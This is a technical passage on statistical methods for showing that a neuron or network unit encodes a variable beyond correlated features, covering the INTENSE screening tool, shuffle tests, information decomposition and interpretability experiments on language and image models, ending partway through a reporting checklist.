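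A researcher who claims that a unit encodes B beyond each of 49 other variables, taken one at a time, does not need to correct for testing 49 variables, because the claim requires rejecting all 49 null hypotheses. Each added requirement makes a false claim less likely, so the largest of the 49 p-values is a valid p-value for the whole claim.

Pooling shuffles across units makes it possible to reach small p-values with fewer shuffles per unit. *Decoding locomotion from population neural activity in moving C. elegans* compares each neuron's correlation with the shuffled correlations of all the neurons in the recording. With 100 neurons and 500 shuffles each, the pool contains 50,000 values. The study tests both the activity of each neuron and its rate of change, so the Bonferroni threshold for 100 neurons is 0.05/200 = 0.00025, which 500 shuffles of a single neuron cannot reach. But pooling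 assumes that all neurons have the same null distribution. A neuron whose activity changes unusually slowly has larger chance correlations, so it passes the test too easily. *Mouse entorhinal cortex encodes a diverse repertoire of self-motion signals* describes checks against both each cell's own null distribution and the pooled one.

*Two-stage testing* saves computation by running a few shuffles on every pair and many shuffles only on the promising ones. Any later correction for multiple testing still has to count all the pairs. Suppose there are 100,000 unrelated pairs and 1,000 pass the first stage. A Bonferroni correction for 1,000 tests sets the threshold at 0.00005, but about five of the 100,000 pairs will have p-values that low by chance, and nearly all of them will have passed the first stage. Correcting for all 100,000 tests reduces the expected number of false positives to 0.05.

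### How INTENSE screens neurons

INTENSE, the screening tool by Pospelov and colleagues, combines several of these ideas. In its main application, they recorded hippocampal neurons in 16 mice exploring a box that contained four objects. The 64 sessions lasted about ten minutes each and yielded 30,105 neurons, counting a neuron once for each session it appeared in. The 17 variables were position, speed, head direction, body direction, and yes/no labels for rest, walking, running, freezing, rearing, three zones of the box, each object, and any object. Pairing every neuron with every variable gives about 512,000 pairs.

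INTENSE estimates information with the Gaussian copula method, but first adds terms to each continuous variable so that the method can detect common nonlinear responses. For speed, it adds the squared distance from a central value. In the exclamation-mark example, such a term would give the estimator a measure of strength of feeling as well as sentiment. The added terms explain part of INTENSE's advantage over ordinary correlation, which, with position excluded, detected 54% of the dependencies that INTENSE found. Correlation with the added terms detected 75%.

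The recordings measure fluorescence, which rises when a neuron fires and takes a second or two to fade. INTENSE therefore tries 17 or 25 delays between −2 and +2 seconds and keeps the one that gives the most information. It then tests the pair against circular shifts of the behaviour in two stages:

1. Compare the real value with 100 random shifts. The pair passes only if the real value exceeds all of them.
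2. Compare the real value with up to 10,000 shifts. At most four may reach it, and a curve fitted to the shifted values has to give p < 0.001.

A ten-minute recording, sampled four to six times a second, has only about 2,400 to 3,600 distinct shifts. A p-value calculated by counting shifts therefore can't get close to the Bonferroni threshold of 10⁻⁷, even with more computing, and very small p-values depend on the fitted curve. INTENSE calculates the information at every shift at once with a Fourier transform, which made the test 130 to 220 times faster in a benchmark.

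A pair that passes both stages must also carry at least 0.04 bits of information more than the average shifted pair, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.23. Finally, Pospelov and colleagues excluded most pairs in which the neuron was less active during the behaviour or at higher speeds.

The INTENSE study didn't correct for multiple comparisons, reasoning that a strict correction would make a neuron's result depend on how many other neurons were recorded. Instead, it measured the false-positive rate by pairing neurons with the wrong behaviour, taken from another part of the session or from another mouse. With p < 0.001 as the only criterion, 5.1 to 6.4 of these pairs per thousand passed, rather than the expected one. Most of the excess came from the delay search, because INTENSE chooses the best delay for the real data but doesn't repeat the search for each shift. With the delay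 fixed at zero, the rate was 1.4 to 1.8 per thousand. *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information* lists delays, features and recording sites among the things a researcher has to correct for.

The 0.04-bit threshold reduced the rate of false detections to 0.45–0.60 per thousand, or about 2–3% of the 9,598 accepted pairs. So the minimum effect size did more than the p-value to keep false detections rare. The threshold suits these recordings but may not suit others. In recordings from another laboratory, it would have kept 33% of the significant head-direction pairs from one microscope configuration and 7% from the other. It would also be a poor choice for a sparse unit in a language model. If the unit is active on 2% of inputs, 0.04 bits is more than a quarter of the entropy of its on/off state. A threshold on the share of available information would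 transfer better to other data.

Pospelov and colleagues also tested INTENSE on simulated recordings with 500 neurons and 20 variables. Each neuron responded to one variable, so 500 of the 10,000 neuron-variable pairs (5%) were real. Ordinary significance tests, which treat successive samples as independent, found most of these pairs, but on average only 6–13% of their detections were correct, compared with 5% for random guessing. A test that finds all 500 real pairs with this precision also flags 3,300 to 7,800 of the 9,500 unrelated ones, although at p < 0.001 it should flag about ten.

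In simulations with strong signals and reliable responses, 99% of INTENSE's detections were correct for continuous variables and 92% for yes/no variables, compared with 58% and 61% after the first stage alone. These simulations are good evidence that a screen has to account for slow changes in the data. They don't test how well INTENSE handles correlated features, because the simulated variables were independent.

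### Disentangling several selectivities

In the mouse data, 25.8% of neurons were selective for at least one variable, and 1,480 neurons were selective for two or more. To find out how many of these selectivities came from correlations among the variables, INTENSE takes each pair of a neuron's variables and applies the first of four steps that fits:

1. **Priority rules.** If two variables overlap by definition or are nearly the same, a fixed rule decides which one to keep. Freezing takes priority over rest, running over speed, a particular object over "any object", and body direction over head direction.
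2. **Spatial zones.** If a neuron is selective for both position and a zone, such as the corners, INTENSE checks where the neuron is most active. If that place is in the zone, the two labels become one. Otherwise only position remains.
3. **Unrelated variables.** If the two variables are not significantly related to each other, both remain.
4. **Conditional mutual information.** For the remaining pairs, INTENSE calculates how much of each variable's information about the neuron is left once the other variable is known.

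The balance formula implies that step 3 is safe for independent variables, but a non-significant test doesn't prove independence. *INTENSE Disentanglement*, the documentation for the DRIADA software package that contains INTENSE, states that the program assumes that pairs with a non-significant result reflect true mixed selectivity. The test also compares the two variables only at the same moment. Pospelov and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss slower relationships, such as the one between the direction a mouse faces and its position a few seconds later. This gap could matter a lot, because most of the neurons that still had several selectivities at the end were selective for position and body direction.

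In step 4, the rule for dropping a variable depends on the sign of the interaction information. If it is negative (redundancy) and only one variable keeps at least 10% of its information, INTENSE drops the other. If it is negative and both keep less than 10%, INTENSE drops the one with less information about the neuron. If it is zero or positive (synergy), INTENSE drops a variable only when the other has more than twice as much information about the neuron and a larger CMI.

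These rules give the right answer for the sentiment unit, which keeps none of its 0.320 bits about negation and 40% of its information about sentiment. But they would also drop negation for the mixed unit, which keeps only 4% of its information about negation, although a within-stratum test on 1,000 reviews would typically detect that effect. If an annotator mislabels 10% of the reviews, the sentiment unit keeps 28% of its information about negation, so INTENSE would wrongly report both variables.

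INTENSE doesn't test the CMI for significance. If a neuron carries 0.05 bits of information about a variable, the 10% limit is 0.005 bits. For a scalar variable, chance alone produces an average CMI of that size in a recording with about 140 independent samples. Ten minutes of data could easily contain that few independent samples when behaviour and fluorescence change slowly.

### From 1,480 neurons to 868

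After all four steps, 868 neurons still had two or more selectivities. Pospelov and colleagues conclude that correlations among behavioural variables explained 41.4% of the apparent mixed selectivity. They attribute most of the reduction to the priority rules and the zone step.

Only 260 pairs of variables reached the CMI step. INTENSE kept both selectivities in 92.7% of them and dropped one in the other 19. The CMI step can therefore account for at most 19 of the 612 neurons that lost their multiple selectivity, or about 3%.

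Many of the fixed rules are reasonable. A mouse is defined as running when its speed exceeds 5 cm/s, so a neuron labelled for both running and speed doesn't necessarily have two selectivities. But the 41.4% depends on how many overlapping labels the researchers included. Without "any object" or "freezing", fewer neurons would have been labelled multiply selective initially, and the reduction would have been smaller.

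The rule for head and body direction is harder to defend for individual neurons. The two variables are closely related but distinct, and INTENSE labels every neuron selective for both as a body-direction neuron without calculating its CMI. Pospelov and colleagues derived the rules from preliminary analyses across their behavioural datasets, so they have some empirical basis, but this rule can still mislabel individual neurons even if it is right for most.

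The 92.7% is evidence that, once the overlapping labels are removed, two related variables usually each provide some information the other doesn't. It doesn't measure how often the neuron truly responds to both, because a badly measured variable or an unrecorded one could also leave more than 10% of the information.

A further simulation gives better evidence that some of the remaining mixed selectivity is real. Pospelov and colleagues took the recorded behaviour of the mice, with its correlations intact, and added simulated neurons that each responded to only one variable. They estimated that 4.5% (95% interval 3.7–5.4%) of such neurons would keep two or more selectivities if they carried as much information as the real ones. Among the real selective neurons, 11.2% did, and none of 2,000 simulated draws reached that figure.

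At an error rate of 4.5%, INTENSE would wrongly classify about 350 neurons as multiply selective, so its known errors could account for up to roughly 40% of the 868. However, each simulated neuron responded to a variable exactly as the researchers had recorded it. A real neuron might respond to something they measured badly or not at all, such as where the mouse is looking, and so appear selective for both position and body direction. The comparison is therefore evidence against every neuron encoding just one of the 17 *recorded* variables.

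In the same simulations, neurons that did respond to both position and body direction kept both labels in all 330 cases where INTENSE had detected both. INTENSE therefore doesn't seem to discard real mixed selectivity, at least for this combination.

### Forcing a winner

Dropping one of two variables makes a cleaner map of what neurons encode, but sometimes the data don't justify the choice. If each variable keeps less than 10% of its information about the neuron after accounting for the other, either could explain nearly all of the other's relationship with the neuron. INTENSE keeps the one with more information, which may be the one the researchers measured more accurately. It would be more honest to report that the neuron encodes at least one of the two.

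The rule for synergy can discard a variable even when conditioning on the other variable doesn't reduce the neuron's information about it. Suppose a neuron has 0.100 bits of information about X and 0.045 bits about a related variable Y, and each value rises by 0.005 bits once the other variable is known. INTENSE drops Y because the neuron has more than twice as much information about X, although the neuron encodes Y beyond X by the definition used here.

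Even the option to keep both variables is ambiguous. DRIADA returns 0 or 1 when it selects one variable and 0.5 otherwise, which it describes as "Both variables contribute - undistinguishable". A score of 0.5 could therefore mean that the neuron responds to both variables or that the data don't show which one matters. A screen should report separately whether the CMI is significant for both variables, one, or neither. If neither is significant, the researcher should also report the power of the test.

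### One variable at a time, or all at once

INTENSE conditions on one other variable at a time, which isn't enough if B depends on several variables that also affect the unit. Suppose A₁ and A₂ are independent features, the unit is their sum plus noise, and B is their sum plus separate noise. If every term is Gaussian with a variance of 1, the unit has 0.424 bits of information about B. Conditioning on either feature alone leaves 0.208 bits, or 49%, so the unit still appears to encode B, but conditioning on both together leaves 0 bits.

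A *generalised linear model*, or GLM, controls for all the recorded variables at once. It predicts the unit's activity from a weighted sum of the variables, sometimes passed through a fixed nonlinear function. The unit is taken to encode a variable only if including that variable improves predictions on new data. *Mouse entorhinal cortex encodes a diverse repertoire of self-motion signals* cites accounting for correlated variables as an advantage of a similar model over shuffling. However, if the model fits the response to A badly, B can seem to add information, as it can with a weak baseline probe.

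Pospelov and colleagues compared INTENSE with several versions of a GLM using the F₁ score, which is high only if a method finds most of the real relationships and makes few false detections. On simulated neurons that responded to a sum of two variables, INTENSE scored 0.59 to 0.83 and the best GLMs scored 0.26 to 0.41. Neither method made a false detection on 200 unresponsive neurons. The gap remained when they gave the GLM more flexible response curves or adjusted both methods to the same false-positive rate.

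In the recordings from another laboratory, INTENSE found 77% of the cells that the original researchers had labelled as head-direction cells, while a GLM found 29%. However, only INTENSE could search for the best delay in this comparison.

Both comparisons test detection. The simulated variables were independent, and INTENSE ran without its disentanglement steps on both the simulated and real data. The results support using INTENSE to find candidate relationships, but they don't show that pairwise conditioning is as good as a GLM at identifying which of several correlated variables a neuron encodes.

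Researchers can run a fast screen on half of the inputs, then test the candidates on the other half while conditioning on all the related variables together, for example with the generalised covariance measure. Because the second half played no part in choosing the candidates, the correction for multiple testing has to cover only the tests run on that half. With 500 candidates, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0001 instead of 10⁻⁷. Splitting the data is easier with a language model than with a mouse, since researchers can usually collect more text. It is also worth running the conditional test on a random sample of the rejected units, to check whether the screen missed any like the XOR unit.

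### Comparing units that carry different amounts of information

After a screen, a researcher may want to know which units combine features synergistically and which carry mostly redundant information. Raw values can mislead if some units are noisier than others. *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems* (Liardi, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a Gaussian system in which only the amount of noise changes. In the terms used here, the unit is R = 0.5A + 0.5B + noise, where A and B each have a variance of 20 and their covariance is 10. The table gives the decomposition under the minimum mutual information definition. Neither feature provides unique information because the two are equally informative.

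| Variance of the noise | Total I(R;A,B) | Redundant | Synergistic | Interaction information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 0.876 | 1.124 | +0.248 |
| 100 | 0.101 | 0.074 | 0.027 | −0.048 |

The unit weighs the features the same way in both rows, but it appears mostly synergistic when noise is low and mostly redundant when noise is high. Dividing by the total doesn't remove this effect, because the redundant share still rises from 44% to 74%. The interaction information, which doesn't depend on any disputed definition of redundancy, also changes sign. Noise in the recordings may therefore partly explain why INTENSE found redundancy in 54.2% of the 260 pairs that reached its CMI step.

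Liardi and colleagues propose comparing each system with random systems that have the same total information. Their method, NuMIT, works as follows:

1. Calculate the unit's total information about A and B, and decompose it.
2. Generate a random system with random weights and random correlations, and adjust its noise until its total information matches the unit's.
3. Decompose the random system's information.
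4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and find where the unit's redundancy, unique information and synergy rank among the random values.

A synergy rank of 0.9 means that the unit has more synergy than 90% of random systems with the same total information. For the system in the table, the ranks stayed nearly constant as the noise increased. An earlier version of the paper, by Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024), also describes a method for on/off units. The method draws random probabilities for the two features, picks one of seven logic gates such as OR or XOR, and flips the gate's output at random just often enough to match the total information.

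Liardi and colleagues applied NuMIT to brain recordings from people who had taken LSD, ketamine or psilocybin. Compared with placebo, the drugs lowered the total information between past and future brain activity and every part of its decomposition. Dividing each part by the total gave mostly non-significant results, but NuMIT showed higher synergy and lower redundancy for all three drugs. So synergy was lower in absolute terms, but higher than in typical random systems with the same total information.

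With NuMIT, two definitions of redundancy also gave more similar results for the effects of each drug. The correlations between their results ranged from −0.44 to 0.49 after division by the total and from 0.69 to 0.79 with NuMIT. In the main analysis, which combined the drugs, the correlations rose only from −0.10 to 0.11 for synergy and from −0.05 to 0.18 for redundancy.

The ranks depend on which random systems the researcher generates, and Liardi and colleagues recommend choosing systems that resemble the real one. Units tested on the same inputs share the same relationship between A and B, so it would make sense to keep that relationship fixed and randomise only the responses. With limited data, the plug-in estimate of a real unit's synergy is too high, while the random systems' information values are known exactly, so the researcher should correct the bias before ranking the unit.

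Ranks can also be unstable when a part of the decomposition is zero. Liardi and colleagues found that the synergy rank dropped suddenly when the raw synergy vanished, and they advise treating such cases separately. In a large screen, many units will have no synergy, so it is safer to rank only those with a significant CMI. If many of these units exceed every random system, their ranks will all be 1. *Synergy mediates long-range correlations in the visual cortex near criticality* applies NuMIT to pairs of neurons and avoids such ties by reporting how many standard deviations each value lies from the average for random systems.

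## Tests on artificial networks, and whether the network uses the variable

Researchers who study artificial networks have several advantages over those who record from brains. Activations are usually noiseless, so one presentation of each input is enough. Text and images are plentiful. Researchers can record every unit and create inputs in which the correlated feature A and the candidate variable B vary independently.

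The choice of A matters more when activations are noiseless, because the input then completely determines the activation. If A were the exact text of each review, the conditional mutual information (CMI) would be zero for every unit and every B. A positive result therefore holds only relative to the chosen A, which must leave out some information about the input.

Label errors also matter more in larger datasets. With a million film reviews, one wrong label in a thousand is enough to make the sentiment unit seem to encode negation.

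### Balanced inputs

If the researcher uses 250 reviews of each of the four kinds, sentiment no longer predicts whether a review contains a negation word. By the balance formula, an ordinary test of R against B is then enough to show that the unit encodes B beyond A.

| Unit | Natural I(R;B) | Natural I(R;B\|A) | Balanced I(R;B) | Balanced I(R;B\|A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment unit | 0.320 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
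| Negation unit | 0.320 | 0.122 | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| Mixed unit | 0.320 | 0.012 | 0 | 0.038 |
| XOR unit | 0 | 0.469 | 0 | 1 |

The mixed and XOR units respond to negation in opposite directions in the two kinds of review, so on balanced inputs the responses cancel and the units have no ordinary information about negation. A balanced set can therefore replace the conditional test for showing that a unit responds to B, but not for showing that it doesn't. The within-stratum shuffle detects both units when run on the balanced set.

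One way to get such a set is to select natural reviews, which keeps the text ordinary. But each of the rarer kinds makes up 5% of reviews, so finding 250 of each means searching about 5,000. Selection balances only the features the researcher chose, so length may still correlate with negation.

Writing the reviews gives more control but may produce inputs unlike those the network normally receives. If every negative review in natural text contained a negation word and no positive review did, the CMI on natural text would be zero by definition. A unit might still respond to negation in specially written reviews. That response would be a fact about the network, but not evidence that the unit carries extra information about negation on the text the network normally receives.

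### Separating a concept from its words

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, used generated inputs to find neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, that respond to Python constructs. The word "for" can start a loop, but it also appears in comments and strings, so a neuron may respond to the word (A) instead of its role (B).

For each of 188 constructs, a program generated 720 prompts with the construct's word in its role and 720 with the same word in a comment, a string, a name or another role. The program chose the names, nesting, length and nearby code at the rates found in 253,398 public Python files. Each neuron's score is the difference between its average activations on the two kinds of prompt, divided by the usual spread of its activations on ordinary code. A second batch of prompts gave nearly the same scores, with a median cosine similarity of 0.986.

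Wilam also shuffled the role labels among the prompts for each of 31 constructs. Because the prompts for a construct share the same word, this is close to a within-stratum shuffle. For every construct, the real scores were at least 7.2 times the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores.

But the prompts were not fully balanced. Statements such as "for" and "with" tend to appear near particular other statements, and for eight constructs the program failed to match these nearby statements. Correcting the mismatch changed the "for" scores about three times as much as drawing new prompts did, and the "with" scores 5.5 times as much. Shuffling the labels can't detect this problem, because it also breaks the link between role and nearby statements.

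The scores also depended on the input distribution. Reweighting the prompts to a different mix of surrounding code typically changed the scores 2.3 times as much as drawing new prompts.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied units that seem to detect reasoning. Text that works through a problem contains many words like "wait" and "but", so such a unit may respond only to those words. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the researchers selected the 100 sparse autoencoder units whose activations differed most between reasoning and other text. They inserted a few of the words or phrases that most strongly activate each unit into text without reasoning.

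The insertions significantly raised the activation of 45–90% of the units, counting small effects. For the remaining units, Ma and colleagues had a language model write counterexamples, such as non-reasoning text that activates the unit and paraphrased reasoning that doesn't. They examined 248 units this way and judged none to be genuine reasoning features.

These tests mostly change the words (A) while keeping the presence or absence of reasoning (B) fixed. They show that the units' responses (R) depend on the words, so the units don't encode reasoning alone. They don't show that I(R;B|A) is zero, which would mean that the responses carry no information about reasoning beyond what the words provide. A unit that responds both to "wait" and to reasoning would also fail these tests, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't exclude such mixtures. Testing for encoding beyond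 words would require reasoning and non-reasoning texts that contain the same words equally often.

People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic script, so researchers can change a sentence's tokens without changing its meaning. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, compared which sparse autoencoder units were active for 30 sentences and their paraphrases in five Gemma models. Of the units active for either of two texts, an average of 58% were active for both when the texts were the same sentence in two scripts, compared with 28% when they were unrelated sentences.

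The two versions of a sentence also share word order and length, which could explain part of the difference. Comparing a sentence in one script with a paraphrase in the other reduces this problem, and the overlap was still 0.47. This is good evidence that many active units depend on something other than the tokens, but it doesn't identify what any particular unit encodes.

Other studies control for token frequency or training. *Darkness Visible* (2026) examined seven language model neurons that tend to be active when the next token is predictable. The model's highest next-token probability just before their layer averaged 0.249 when all seven were active and 0.057 when none were. This relationship held after controlling for token frequency. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) found apparent concept neurons even in an untrained model, concentrated in the first layer, and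 attributed them to words the inputs shared.

### Information measures in artificial networks

Few studies of artificial networks test CMI against a conditional null distribution. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, do use CMI, but as a descriptive score. They wanted to know when a network develops units that each encode a single variable, or *source*. For each unit and source, they calculate

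C = I(R; source | all other sources) / H(source | all other sources)

This is the unit's conditional sensitivity to the source, with all the other sources as A. Dorrell and colleagues divide each unit's largest C by the sum of its C values, average these shares over units, and rescale the result so that 1 means complete specialisation and 0 means equal information about every source. If there are two sources and every unit has C values of 0.8 and 0.2, the average share is 0.8 and the rescaled score is 0.6.

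In one experiment, Dorrell and colleagues gave a network with 25 hidden units a 9 × 9 image with a single lit pixel. The network had to report which of nine regions contained the pixel ("where") and the pixel's position within that region ("what"). They limited the network to non-negative activations and penalised large activations and weights. When all 81 combinations of "what" and "where" were equally common, separate groups of units encoded "what" and "where".

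They then made the sources dependent in different ways. Removing combinations from one corner of the grid, where both sources have extreme values, produced many mixed units. Making some combinations more common than others had much less effect, even when the sources shared as much information as they did with the corner removed. Networks that reconstructed three numbers or generated images showed the same pattern.

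Their explanation is based on energy use. A unit that adds two sources needs a baseline high enough to keep its activation from going below zero. If both sources can reach their minimum together, the baseline has to cover both drops, and two separate units use less energy. If that combination never occurs, a lower baseline is enough and mixing can save energy. So mixed units may be common precisely when some combinations of A and B are missing from the training data. Balanced inputs that include those combinations would then take the network outside its usual range.

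In a noiseless network, C can equal 1 even for a source that hardly affects the unit, for the same reason that CMI can be infinite. The size of C therefore means little unless the bin width or noise level is stated.

Dorrell and colleagues also offer a linear version for networks with a linear output. It takes the information a linear predictor extracts about all the sources and subtracts the information it extracts about all but one. This works only if the predictor models the sources jointly. If it predicts each source separately, the terms for the other sources cancel, leaving only the unconditional information about the source that was left out. Conditional probing avoids this problem by giving the probe the other sources as inputs.

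Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022), in *Prune and distill*, measured the ordinary information that units in VGG-16, a network that classifies photographs, carry about image properties. They recorded 250 units per layer on 1,500 images, sorted activations and image properties into 20 equal-width bins, applied the Panzeri–Treves correction, and divided the information by the entropy of the property. Information about contrast peaked in the third convolutional layer and information about edge orientation in the fifth. In later layers, both fell below the levels in an untrained network.

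The measurements of each property didn't control for the others. Patches with sharp edges have high contrast, and an edge detector usually responds more strongly when contrast is high. The early peak in contrast information therefore doesn't show that units encode contrast beyond edges.

The orientation results also come from only 500 images per unit, for a table of 400 cells. The first-order bias before correction is about 0.5 bits, compared with a maximum entropy of 4.3 bits. The comparison with the untrained network helps with this problem because both networks were given the same kind of data, but it does not help with correlated properties.

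Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, searched for units that carry information about diagnoses in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables. They used emergency department records, with 352 to 7,512 training samples per task. To build the null distribution, they shuffled diagnoses between patients, keeping each patient's diagnoses together. This preserves the relations among diagnoses but breaks every link between the diagnoses and the unit, so the test checks only whether the unit is independent of all of them. After correction for multiple testing, fewer than 1% of units were significant.

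Many of the diagnoses overlap by definition. Heart failure is a circulatory disease, so a unit that responds to circulatory disease will also carry information about heart failure. Knauer and colleagues report the share of a unit's total information that belongs to each diagnosis, but this share can't distinguish a diagnosis the unit responds to from one that only overlaps with it. In the film example, negation accounts for 38% of the total for both the sentiment unit and the mixed unit, although only the mixed unit responds to negation. Knauer and colleagues suggest partial information decomposition for future work. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) derives null distributions mathematically for a similar measure, but it also treats one concept at a time.

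Simulated networks are useful for checking the methods themselves. In *DRIADA*, Pospelov, Plusnin and colleagues (2026) analysed a simulated network whose activity patterns form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Four separate parts of the software recovered this shape. Testing how a method handles correlated features requires simulated units that each respond to only one of several correlated variables, as in the INTENSE study.

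### Conditioning on other units

Researchers can observe every unit in an artificial network, so some condition on other units instead of on features of the input. This tests whether a unit carries information about B that the other units lack. For example, if a network contains two exact copies of the negation unit, each carries 0.122 bits of information about negation given sentiment, but none given the other copy. A unit can therefore encode B beyond A and still be replaceable.

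Conversely, if the sentiment unit is the only one in the network that carries information about the review, it has 0.320 bits of information about negation given all the other units, even though it doesn't respond to negation when sentiment is fixed.

*C02 — Conditional Mutual Information*, a page from a framework for validating claims about circuits, applies this idea to attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. It measures how much information a head has about the model's output given the other heads in the circuit, and calls the head redundant if the value is near zero. Removing a head with a value of zero can still change the output, for example when two heads are identical but later layers read only the one removed.

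*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) also conditions on other units. It tested 512 highly active sparse autoencoder units from Pythia-70M, a small language model, on 4,096 film review sentences. For each unit, it generated a *knockoff*, an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other units but no link to sentiment once the real units are known. A regression then predicted sentiment from the real units and their knockoffs. The method selected units with clearly larger coefficients than their knockoffs, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries.

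The method selected 129 of the 512 units, and Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. But the null hypothesis for each unit is that it adds no information about sentiment beyond the other 511, so two identical sentiment units would both satisfy it. A selected unit may still encode only a correlated feature, because a unit that detects negation words can help predict sentiment. The guarantee on false discoveries relies on a Gaussian model, which fits sparse activations poorly.

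### Information that the network doesn't use

The main objection to information measures is that a unit may carry information that the rest of the network does not use. If someone set all the negation unit's outgoing weights to zero, its CMI would remain 0.122 bits, but the unit could not affect the output. CMI depends only on the joint distribution of R, A and B, so even a perfect estimate of it would not show whether the network uses the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that such information may be left over from earlier processing.

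Testing for use requires changing something and observing the effect on the output.

Another test uses input pairs that differ only in B. For the film reviews, a suitable pair is "the plot was dull" and "the plot was not interesting". Deleting "not" from the second sentence would not give a suitable pair, because it would also change the sentiment. If the unit's activation differs consistently between the two sentences across many such pairs, negation affects the unit when sentiment is fixed. If the model's predicted rating also differs, negation affects the output, though possibly through other units.

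**Activation replacement**, or *activation patching*, can test how much of the input's effect on the output passes through the unit. The researcher runs the model on one review but replaces the unit's activation with its value from the other. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2025) divides the resulting change in output by the change from swapping the whole input. If swapping the reviews changes the predicted rating by 0.5 stars and replacing the unit's activation changes it by 0.1, the unit accounts for a fifth of the effect.

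The two reviews in a pair must match on A, sentiment. If one were positive and the other negative, replacing the sentiment unit's activation would change the output, and the unit would seem to transmit negation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists other ways patching can mislead: the copied value may not fit its new context, several circuits may do the same job, or the behaviour may depend on a combination of activations. It recommends combining patching with ablation and with control patches from unrelated states.

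**Ablation** removes a unit's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero. This is a blunt test for encoding beyond A, because it removes everything the unit carries, including its information about sentiment. An alternative is to replace the activation with its value from a random review of the same sentiment, which is equivalent to a within-stratum shuffle inside the running network. This removes the unit's link with negation, but also anything else the unit carries at fixed sentiment, such as length, so the researcher still has to check that the change in output depends on negation.

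Every intervention needs a comparison, since damaging any part of a network may change its output. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) compares each set of neurons with five random sets of the same size. Ranking six sets can't give a p-value below 1/6 for a single concept, so the study adds up the ranks across concepts.

### Agreement and disagreement with interventions

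Some studies find that the network uses the information they detected. *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) used probes to locate a wave's frequency in TabPFN's activations. Replacing the activations along a few of the directions that carry frequency with those from another wave moved the predictions towards that wave. With other directions, it took more than 100 of the 192 to have a meaningful effect.

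For each of 16 Python constructs, Wilam set the highest-scoring 5% of neurons to zero and measured the model's loss where grammar fixes the next token. Late in training, this raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats (0.58 bits) more than removing random sets of the same size, and the difference was positive for 14 constructs. However, the high-scoring neurons tended to respond to many constructs, so removing them may do more general damage than removing random neurons. Removing the high-scoring neurons for a different construct would be a stricter control.

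The same experiment suggests that information can appear in a network before the network makes much use of it. After 4.2 billion training tokens, linear probes already identified a word's role with a median accuracy of 99.8%. But removing the high-scoring neurons at that stage raised the loss by only 0.06 nats more than removing random ones, compared with 0.25 nats more after 84 billion tokens.

In image networks that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found a clearer difference between what probes can read and what the network uses. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the object tokens, but replacing those tokens' activations didn't affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count.

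*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in Chameleon-7B, a model for images and text. Probes could distinguish navigation problems from Boolean logic problems in all layers, but interventions worked in only a few. The two kinds of problem differ in vocabulary, which may be why the probes succeeded in every layer. In a second model, BAGEL, the information was concentrated in particular layers, but changing the activations there along a single direction had no effect.

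A network may use a unit even if removing it has only a weak effect. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed sparse autoencoder units that respond to a single word. This significantly lowered the model's score for that word in 178 of 208 combinations of model, autoencoder and layer. But with one family of autoencoders, LlamaScope, the word's rank among the model's predictions stayed within a factor of two of its original rank 96–98% of the time. Cho and colleagues interpret this as local redundancy, meaning that other units can compensate for the missing one. The result depended on which autoencoder they used, even for the same language model.

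The measured effect also depends on the form of the intervention. Roy and colleagues trained 90 variational autoencoders, which compress images into a few numbers and reconstruct them. Within each dataset, models whose numbers each captured one property more cleanly tended to show weaker effects when the researchers changed those numbers. They measured near-zero effects in models that use a fixed set of codes instead of continuous numbers, and attribute this to the method, which assumes that a number can change continuously.

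The effects of amplifying a unit can also be hard to interpret. When Ma and colleagues strongly amplified three supposed reasoning units, accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. The units can affect the output, but amplifying a unit this strongly may disrupt a model whatever the unit normally does.

Most of these studies compare interventions with probes or average activations, so it is still an open question how often a network makes no use of a unit with a positive CMI. The design of *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) could help answer this. The study ranks the same sparse autoencoder units by how much a truthfulness probe relies on them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's true/false answer is to them, then intervenes on the units each ranking selects. Ranking units by CMI instead would test that measure directly.

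### A reporting checklist

Readers can judge a claim that a unit encodes B beyond A only if the report describes the inputs, measurements and controls. A *positive control* is a case where the test should find an effect, such as the simulated unit used to check the test's power.

A *negative control* is a case in which the test shouldn't give a positive result. It is better to simulate a unit that follows a second, independent measurement of A, and condition on the first, than to simulate one that follows the recorded A itself. Errors in the recorded A will then show up as a positive CMI, whereas a unit that follows the record would pass even if the record were full of errors.

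An untrained network is a control for a different claim, that the network *learned* to encode B, because random weights can also pass on information about B when A is fixed. In Wilam's untrained model, probes on the neurons of a single layer identified a word's role with a median accuracy of 80%.

The last column gives an invented report on the negation unit.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
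| Input distribution | Source of the inputs, count of each combination of A and B, and what counts as an independent sample | 1,000 natural film reviews (450, 50, 50 and 450 of the four kinds), one activation per review |
| Conditioning set | Every feature in A, how the researchers measured it, and its error rate | Sentiment; two annotators agree on 98% of reviews, which implies about 1% errors each |
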